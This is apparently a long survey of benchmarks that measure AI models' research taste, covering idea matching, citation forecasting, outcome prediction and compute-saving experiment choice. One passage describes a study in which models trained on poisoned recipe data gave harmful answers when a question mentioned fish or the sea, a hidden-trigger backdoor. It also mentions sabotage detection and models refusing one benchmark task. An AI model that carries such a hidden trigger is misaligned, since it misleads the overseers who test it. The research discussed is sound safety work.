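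Giving some agents a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, and letting others read proposals from an earlier round, hardly changed idea matching. The agents with the map came last on citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons. Zhong and colleagues also enlarged some groups up to 17-fold, until there were as many proposals as human papers, but matching levelled off well below the human level.

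### Are the unmatched ideas any good?

The main objection to these tests is that they reward agents for following popular topics. If hundreds of laboratories rush into a topic, an agent can score well by proposing the same work, but it scores zero for an important idea that nobody else has had. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers explore too close to what they already know, and an agent trained on a test built from their papers would learn the same habit. In alignment, a neglected problem may be exactly what people want an agent to find.

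Zhong and colleagues accept that matching measures agreement with a community rather than merit. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents without telling them the source. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers, and half of each group had a match in the other. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

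| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a match | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Unmatched proposals scored 26 points lower than unmatched papers on expected success, while the gap between matched documents was 15 points. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not missed opportunities.

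The review has several weaknesses as a reply to the objection. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so they could often tell when they were rating an AI's proposal and may have marked it down for that reason. They also read the abstracts, which for finished papers usually report that the method worked, as no proposal can. That would inflate the papers' scores for expected success, although it would not explain why unmatched proposals scored below matched ones. Finally, the reviewers come from the research community whose choices set the standard. If they share its dislike of unfamiliar ideas, they would give unmatched proposals low scores even if the proposals were good.

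An average can also hide a few excellent ideas. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and thought it was a human paper. Another gave 25 to a real 2026 paper on detecting sabotage by AI research agents and guessed that an AI had written it.

The review is reasonable evidence that the typical unmatched proposal is not a good idea that researchers overlooked. It does not support ranking models by how well their proposals match human ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5. One possible reason is that vague proposals are easier to match.

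### Proposals that resemble one another

AI proposals also tend to resemble each other. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of each document's idea, by weight, that appeared in no similar document in the same group. This share was 84–88% for human papers and 13–19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents that could choose any topic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with the same freedom worked on 36 different tasks in automated research, while an equal number of human papers covered 200.

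*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method. For each of a set of human papers, the study identified earlier works that had probably inspired it, then asked models for a new idea based on those works. The models' ideas clustered around particular kinds of opportunity and styles of research, and were less varied than the human papers.

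Wider reading is not enough to make agents' ideas as diverse as those of human researchers. Once agents had assigned topics, four of the six models in IdeaTaste cited up to three times as diversely as humans, but their ideas still overlapped more. Assigning topics did help a great deal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents with a topic and access to earlier proposals reached 52–63% on idea diversity, and K2 Horizon, another of the six models, reached 77–85%, almost the human level. Research communities do better when their members try different approaches, so anyone running many agents has good reason to assign topics rather than let each agent choose.

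### Predicting which work will do well

In other tests, models judge work instead of proposing it. For *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement learning for language models, by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models then read the papers' core ideas two at a time and recommended one from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when prompted to predict citations.

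No human attempted the task, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Every paper had at least 20 citations, which left out the weak papers that human reviewers are best at spotting. The test could also detect skill only if it was strong, because with 38 papers the correlation between a random ranking and the true one falls between −0.32 and 0.32 about 95% of the time.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models records of language-processing papers from 2021 to 2024. The tasks included predicting which of four 2025 papers had the most citations and which of four award tiers a paper had reached. Searching the records with software tools improved citation forecasts by about 10 points on average but barely changed award forecasts. The best model got 34% of the 2025 awards right, compared with 25% for guessing. The citation counts date from November 2025, only months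 after the papers appeared, so they reflect early attention more than lasting value.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, scored 200 ideas from one model, Llama 3.3, by the later papers they resembled. Half of the ideas came from a version that searched the literature first. Each idea received the score of its most influential match among 27,589 papers:

score = 0.6 × citations (from 0 to 1, relative to the most cited paper) + 0.4 if a top conference accepted it

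An idea scored zero if no paper was similar enough to it. The ideas written after a literature search averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, although another model rated the two groups as equally good. Among the literature-based ideas, those that this model rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29).

Jiang interprets this as a sign that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But the measure makes this result almost inevitable, because a truly novel idea resembles fewer papers. Citations also count for little in the score. The literature-based ideas have a median score of 0.403, which a paper can reach by appearing at a top conference, even with a tiny fraction of the most cited paper's citations. The score therefore depends mainly on whether an idea resembles a paper that a top conference accepted, which is more likely for an idea in a crowded topic.

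In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on decisions closer to those a research manager makes. Their 500 tasks include picking the research direction that will gain momentum, identifying a field's bottleneck and ranking projects for a team. They compared models that answered directly with agents that first gathered evidence from the earlier literature.

The agents' answers were usually more persuasive, but matched later developments only slightly better. With GPT-5.2, for example, one agent raised persuasiveness, as scored by a statistical model trained on human ratings, from 0.69 to 0.74, and agreement with the later literature from 0.62 to 0.65. In one case, an agent ranked a project on evaluating robots and other embodied systems last because the tools were immature. It supported this well from the literature, but the reference answer ranked the project first. Making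 agents check how their evidence bore on the decision before answering raised agreement by 0.03. Someone who relies on an agent's written case for a project could easily take good sourcing as a sign that the agent had predicted well.

Tian and colleagues included only questions whose answers a researcher could have inferred from earlier trends. This makes the scoring fairer, but it excludes the questions with surprising answers, which would best distinguish unusual judgment from following a trend.

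### When the model has already seen the answers

All of these tests assume that the model has no information from after the chosen date. Restricting its searches does not guarantee this, because its training data may include later papers. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) gives this warning about its own benchmark, which covers 52 machine learning topics. One of its tasks provides papers up to 1 July 2024 and tests predictions about the next four months, but the training data of any model trained since then may cover that period. Telling a model to ignore later information does not reliably help, according to research reviewed in *OracleProto* (2026).

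Jiang's test clearly has a problem of this kind, because its literature stops in June 2023 but the model's training data run to December 2023. The model could have been trained on some of the papers it was meant to predict, so the six-month gap is not the safety margin Jiang describes. Both versions of the system used the same model, so this affects their scores more than the comparison between them.

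Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers for names that appeared only after their cutoff dates and found 117 candidates, none of which was a leak. This search would catch a model that repeats the name of a later system, but not one that remembers only in general which topics became popular. In IdeaTaste, the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four that might have seen the 2026 papers reached 14%. Leakage therefore doesn't seem to have raised the scores much, though the two groups of models differ in other ways.

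*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on events after their training data ended, which removes leaks, and found that they still forecast poorly, even when given the relevant earlier science.

The safest approach is to collect proposals before the papers exist. Zhong and colleagues do this with a public leaderboard that scores today's proposals against future publications. But companies now release leading models every few weeks, so by the time the papers appear, the scores are for models that few people still use.

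### Completing alignment papers

The test closest to alignment research is *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026), a LessWrong post from July. Its author used Claude Opus 4.8 to split each of four recent alignment papers into a main finding and the experiments that support or extend it. Seven models received only the main finding and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. A hidden experiment counted as recovered if a proposal varied the same thing and measured it in a comparable way, even if the proposal predicted the opposite result.

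Scores varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals each, the models together recovered all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third and 2 of 7 from the last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the newest model, Claude Fable 5, on every paper, although each score is an average of only four runs and the margins of error are wide.

In the hardest paper, researchers trained models on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. These models behaved well on standard tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments applied this finding to "inoculation prompting", which uses a prompt such as "you are an evil assistant" during training to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. None of the models being tested for research taste proposed the connection.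 Even after the author revealed one of these experiments, they seldom found another.

Making the connection may require wide-ranging judgment that models lack. It is also one of many directions the researchers could have taken, and models were prompted for controls and extensions of the main finding, which may have steered them away from it. Without a score for human alignment researchers, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to poor taste.

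Allowing 64 proposals also rewards volume, whereas a researcher with taste would put the best experiments first. The models eventually recovered all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, but with only four proposals they recovered between 0.2 and 2.2. On the paper with 12 hidden experiments, though, Sonnet 4.6 recovered an average of 3.2 with four proposals, so some follow-ups are easy to predict.

A commenter noticed that the original memorisation check had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out after the model's release. The author conceded that the check was poor and ran another, which asked models to name each paper's authors from its title. For the hardest paper, three models named four of the five authors, probably because most of the authors had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject. The commenter and the author agreed that memorisation was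 unlikely to explain the results.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tests smaller decisions with yes-or-no questions that each contrast a published paper's choice with a plausible alternative. One choice is whether to present a result as the headline finding or a supporting check. A candidate that takes the alternative does not match the paper, even if the alternative is equally good.

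The same problem affects the alignment papers. For the fish recipes, GPT-5.5 proposed reversing the data, so that the fish recipes were safe and the others poisonous. Sonnet 4.6 proposed giving the finished model to a tester who had not seen the training data, to see whether they could find the trigger. Both ideas counted as misses. Sonnet 4.6's idea bears directly on whether a safety team would catch such a model before release, but someone would have to run the test to learn whether it would have taught researchers more than the paper's experiments.

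## Tests against the outcomes of experiments

Running an experiment shows whether a method works and whether a forecast was right, even when nobody else has had the idea. Experiments cost far more than asking for opinions, so most studies of AI research ideas have relied on opinions alone. Two linked studies, which evaluated the same ideas before and after researchers carried them out, show how misleading those opinions can be.

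### Ideas before and after execution

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as safety or factual accuracy. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a model rewrote both the human and AI ideas in a uniform style. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

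The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea and at only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. An idea could therefore score highly even if reviewers doubted it was feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, to carry out ideas from the first. Each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and AI had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

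| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their advantage on every measure. They ended up scoring below the experts' ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the experts' did, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas.

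Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards they saw weak results and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. Participants replaced human raters with automatic scoring in six AI ideas, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

Selection may explain some of it. The agent wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded duplicates and kept those a model ranked highest, whereas each expert submitted one idea. The best-looking of many candidates tends to look better than it is. If the surface qualities that raised an idea's ranking also appeal to human reviewers, they would overrate the selected ideas too.

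Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about what current models propose. The finding about reviewers is less likely to become outdated. Their scores before the ideas were executed mostly correlated weakly with the scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others. TASTE and similar tests treat the same kind of early opinion as the correct answer.

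### Models approve too many proposals

Reviewers in the first study seldom commented on the design of the experiments. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoundnessBench* that models that screen proposals are lenient too. They drew 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, using a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They kept only papers that ICLR reviewers agreed were clearly high or low in soundness. Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

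On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, of which 20 are sound. At these rates it would approve about 18 of the sound ideas and 59 of the unsound ones, so about three-quarters of its experiments would be badly designed.

Ho and colleagues also told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 20%, but approval of sound ones fell to 36%. The average of the two accuracies, which is 50% for a model that approves everything, hardly moved:

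- standard instructions: (26.0 + 91.8) ÷ 2 = 58.9%
- strict instructions: (80.1 + 36.2) ÷ 2 = 58.2%

For most models, the strict instructions mainly lowered the number of approvals. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6, however, improved from 63% to 69% on this average. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The conference reviewers had read complete papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their soundness scores. To check this, machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound. But the published rates imply that the researchers rejected about three-quarters of the sample, so some of the disagreement may be due to their strictness as well as the models' leniency.

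The models react to obvious faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It has more trouble catching subtler faults, which are the kind a competent agent's proposals are more likely to contain.

### Predicting which idea works better

A more objective test is to predict which of two methods will get the better result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, for example two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. Using a single paper for each pair avoided comparing results from different experimental set-ups.

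They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it an agent that searched earlier papers for relevant evidence. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Students checked the pairs against the papers in several rounds, which reduced the rate of wrong labels they found from 11% to 2.5%.

The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the same search agent, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. They describe the untrained models' scores as no better than guessing, but independent guesses would score 25% under this method. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on 65% of the rest (0.52 ÷ 0.8). Training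 may have raised the score partly by making the answers more consistent.

The comparison with people is much smaller. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%), and each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The result suggests that experts find it hard to predict outcomes, but it is weak evidence that the system predicts them better.

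Wen and colleagues also tested the system on projects from the execution study by Si and colleagues. These projects were unpublished, so no model could have seen them. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline, the standard method it was compared with, and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Because many of the ideas fell short of expectations, always predicting that the baseline would win might also have scored well.

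Published papers usually compare a new method with older ones and report that the new one won, so a model could score well by learning to spot the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method did not lead the system to pick it. Across 289 other surface features, its accuracy averaged 81% when the feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it did not, so such cues helped but cannot account for most of its accuracy.

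Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later got a similar result from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. After training on past results, the model chose the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The pairs of ideas come from public leaderboards and often combine results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided.

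### Predicting how much an idea will help

Newer models can forecast some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning competitions. Five models then read each change and its code, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting correctly 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes in score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

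Bansal and colleagues turn R² into an estimate of how useful a forecaster is for choosing. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea that a model ranks first brings, on average, this share of the improvement that the best idea would bring:

share of the best idea's gain = √R²

For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70%, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, it is 36%.

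These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be designed to make the score worse. In real research, an agent tries to improve the score with every change, and telling a good attempt from a slightly better one is harder than telling an improvement from a change meant to do harm.

They also report that every model underestimates large effects. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of 1 unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61 units. But a forecaster who cannot foresee everything should make cautious predictions, and an unbiased forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would score 0.49 on this measure, not 1. Someone choosing an experiment has only the prediction, so the reverse relationship matters more. When Opus 5.5 predicted one more unit of improvement, the actual gain was about 0.8 units higher (0.49 ÷ 0.61), so by that standard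 its predictions were slightly too extreme.

Models also appear to make better predictions when they can consult records of past experiments, according to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). In a related test by Jaffe and Sherburn, models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same project.

### Choosing between training recipes

A good prediction in a familiar setting may come from a rule of thumb that fails elsewhere. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo et al., 2026) tests for this with 500 questions about training small neural networks. Each question describes an artificial dataset and three training recipes, and the task is to predict which recipe will give the best result. Ren and colleagues ran every recipe ten times and kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two.

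GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 76%, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten human researchers, who each answered 50 of the questions, averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%. The models were much better at choosing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, than at choosing the network's design. The leading models got 85–87% of the optimiser questions right but at most 61% of the design questions. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on design, close to guessing.

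Much of this can be done without a language model. A simple statistical formula, fitted to questions of the same kind, reached 74%. The training runs were short, so recipes that changed the network quickly often won, and a few rules about the size of each change are enough to answer many of the questions.

Ren and colleagues then built 52 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair compared the same recipes on different datasets, and a different recipe won on each. Anyone who ignored the dataset could get at most half of these questions right. Four models scored between 46% and 50%, and they changed their answer in only 6–23% of the pairs. On a separate set of 25 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both questions right in 12%, close to the 11% expected from guessing.

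The networks are tiny and the data is artificial, so the scores may not apply to large models. The failure is still relevant to alignment because researchers often have to judge whether a method that worked on one model will work on another, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project.

### Experiments that agents propose themselves

All of these tests supply the options, but in *rTaste*, Kanke let agents propose their own experiments and then attempted every one, so that the experiments they rejected had outcomes too. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Kanke gave them seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, recent enough that the agents had few follow-up studies to copy.

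Each model worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies, with two proposers, a critic and a leader. Each researcher or team wrote five small experiments and stated in advance what result would count as a pass, such as one method beating another by at least 5 percentage points. It then gave each experiment a probability of passing and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. One of the 84 attempts failed when a provider refused the requests, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

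A separate agent had at most 45 minutes on one machine to run each experiment. It was not given the forecast, the rank or the name of the model that proposed the experiment. Kanke reran the code on a fresh machine to determine whether each experiment had passed, and 412 of the 415 experiments produced a result. Three models then audited the work.

The auditors and two other model judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. An experiment was sound if it followed the plan and gave valid evidence, and new if neither judge had found close earlier work. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Most of the 415 either extended the original paper or checked its claims. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, both alone and in teams.

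The agents' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. Using the pass rate from the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some skill. But another copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so the agents' literature searches and work on the proposals gave them no measurable advantage.

Comparing the models' Brier scores is less useful because the models forecast different experiments. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest score, 0.120, but only 20% of its experiments passed, and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, worse than the 0.21 it would have scored by always forecasting 29%, the actual pass rate of its experiments.

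The agents' rankings were less convincing than their forecasts. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one that the auditors valued most in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment that the agent had written first did nearly as well; the top-ranked experiment's advantage was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agents may have written their best experiment first, which would have left the ranking little to add. But the top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

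### A failed threshold can still be informative

Whether an experiment passes depends partly on where the agent set the threshold, so a pass alone does not show that the experiment succeeded. Four of the agents and teams tested whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewing models judged that all four results supported this hypothesis. Three of the plans required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

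An experiment can also fail because the hypothesis is wrong, which is often worth knowing. The reviewing models rated half of the sound experiments that failed their threshold as informative, mostly because the results were evidence against the hypothesis. They rated the evidence as inconclusive in 20% of those that passed.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, requiring the result to clear the threshold even after allowing for its margin of error. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Yet the two GPT models proposed two-thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Ranking the models by pass rate would therefore have favored Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, whose proposals were less original.

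### Why a good forecaster may choose badly

A forecast covers only how likely a result is, but choosing an experiment also requires judging how useful the result would be. Suppose one agent proposes five experiments and correctly forecasts that each has a 95% chance of passing. Its expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which is excellent, but researchers will learn almost nothing from the results. Another agent proposes five experiments and correctly gives each a 50% chance. Its expected score is worse, at 0.25, although its experiments may be far more useful.

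Kanke's agents tended to favor safer experiments. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. They also tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank them high. In 61% of the sets, the experiment written first appeared on a list of follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% for the one written fifth.

In the competitions that Bansal and colleagues used, the aim is a higher score, so a forecast of the score is also a forecast of value, and better forecasts lead directly to better choices. Most alignment experiments do not aim for a particular result. When a researcher tests whether a model hides its intentions, for example, a confident forecast of the answer may be a reason to spend the time on something else.

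Even when the result being forecast is also the measure of an option's value, a forecaster can get a good average score by recognising hopeless options and still be unable to tell which promising option is best. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's typing study had a similar weakness.

### What the missing human labels affect

No person rated any of the experiments in *rTaste*, which matters much more for some of its results than for others. The Brier scores depend little on anyone's opinion, because a program compared each result with a threshold set in advance. They could still be misleading if the code was wrong, but the auditors judged about nine in ten of the experiments sound. To check the auditors, Kanke had another model insert a fault into copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the faulty copies and none of the originals.

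The figures of 194 and 73 are less certain. The two models that judged novelty often disagreed. Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117, so counting an experiment as new only if both models judged it new was cautious. The auditors agreed moderately well about value, but models can agree because they share a preference. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that proposed experiments.

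The results on first choices are the most vulnerable to bias in the auditors' rankings. The auditors and the agents both favoured obvious follow-ups, so some of the 38% match may come from a taste that models share but experienced researchers do not. The auditors had also seen the outcomes, and they ranked experiments higher if they had passed. This makes a perfect match impossible for an agent choosing in advance and rewards agents for picking experiments that are likely to pass.

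Human ratings would help, but the studies by Si and colleagues suggest collecting them after the experiments, when reviewers can see the results. The agents' rankings also had no consequences, because Kanke ran every experiment. Kanke proposes giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, letting them revise their plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

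## Tests of how much compute good experiment choice saves

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a comparison much like the one Kanke proposes. In TasteVal, their benchmark from October 2026, models and human experts get the same research problems and computing budget. They choose experiments, see the results and decide what to try next, and the benchmark measures how much computing time their choices save. *TastyBench* had earlier described taste this way, on the grounds that a model that picks the right experiments learns more from less compute.

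### How a run works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include selecting training data, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on the solutions, but they published one unused task. That task provides about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The researcher selects 500 million of them, and a standard program trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's error in predicting clean text, averaged equally across the nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and which Chinese pages to leave out.

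A run repeats the following steps:

1. The researcher, who is either a model or a person, describes an experiment in words. In the example task, a first experiment might give each language an equal share without any filtering, as a reference point for later selections.
2. A monitoring model rejects the description if it contains code, or if it is so vague that someone else would have to make the research decisions.
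3. The coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on a single H100 graphics processor and writes a report. The report may not interpret the results or suggest what to do next, and a second monitor enforces this.
4. The researcher reads the report, including a score on a validation set, and designs the next experiment.

The run ends when the processor has been busy for 40 hours or when 120 hours have passed. The result is the score of the researcher's chosen submission on a separate test set that the researcher never sees.

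The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model's score is its average over six attempts at each task. TasteVal therefore compares a model's average attempt with the best attempt from about three experts.

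### Hours saved and scores gained

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier, the expert's hours divided by the model's, at the final score of the weaker run. If the expert ends the 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model ends with the lower score, its 40 hours are compared with the time the expert took to reach that score. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts needed about 3 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks using the geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1 on another average to √(4 × 1), or 2.

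A multiplier of 2 means taking half the time on the same hardware. This is different from using half the hardware for the same time, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results, while extra processors only allow more experiments at once.

A second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores time. It compares final scores after subtracting the score of a deliberately weak submission that took no taste at all:

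performance multiplier = (model's final score − weak score) ÷ (expert's final score − weak score)

If the weak submission scores 20, the expert 60 and the model 64, the performance multiplier is (64 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 1.1, regardless of when the model reached 64.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
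| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. On the seven that they accepted, Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.25 when every other researcher is also scored on those seven.)

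The intervals are wide mainly because there are few tasks and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. An average of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is about twice as efficient on every task. The intervals also treat the expert baseline as fixed, although Jaffe and Sherburn saw large differences between experts, and another 24 people might have set a different baseline. The experts also had more trouble with the format than Opus 5.5 did. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no processor time and became rarer as the experts gained practice, so they probably put the experts at little disadvantage.

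### Why the two trends differ

Among models that were leading at release, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in that rate.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task slows down. Suppose an expert makes 70% of their total improvement in the first 10 hours and the rest in the next 30. A model that reaches only 70% of that improvement in the same 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A later model that matches the expert's final result in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. Its final score is 43% higher than the earlier model's, but its compute multiplier is four times as high. A third model might match the expert's final result after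 20 hours and end 10% ahead, which gives a compute multiplier of 2 but a performance multiplier of only 1.1.

The real figures follow this pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose by 63%.

The slowdown may also explain part of the acceleration. Before December 2025, both multipliers doubled roughly every 14 months. Models have since entered the range where even experts need many hours for a small gain, so each small gain by a model now counts as many hours saved. The compute multiplier could therefore grow faster even if final scores kept improving at a steady rate. Anyone paying for experiments would still see real savings, but the change in trend doesn't show that models began to acquire research judgment faster.

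(Jaffe and Sherburn measure the oldest models against GPT-4 and the newest against Opus 5, then convert the results into expert units, because a comparison with a much stronger or weaker researcher says little. Comparing every model directly with the experts gives a similar doubling time.)

### How models and experts use their hours

Experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. Fable 5.1 seldom cancelled an experiment except because of a bug. Experts cancelled about five per run, which suggests that they were watching for early signs of failure.

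Newer models are better at using the whole budget. Older ones such as o1 often settled on their first workable approach and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of Fable 5.1's still found an improvement after 30 hours.

Models remain worse than the experts at judging whether a result is more than noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect, the best of them will look about 0.9 points better than the average by chance.

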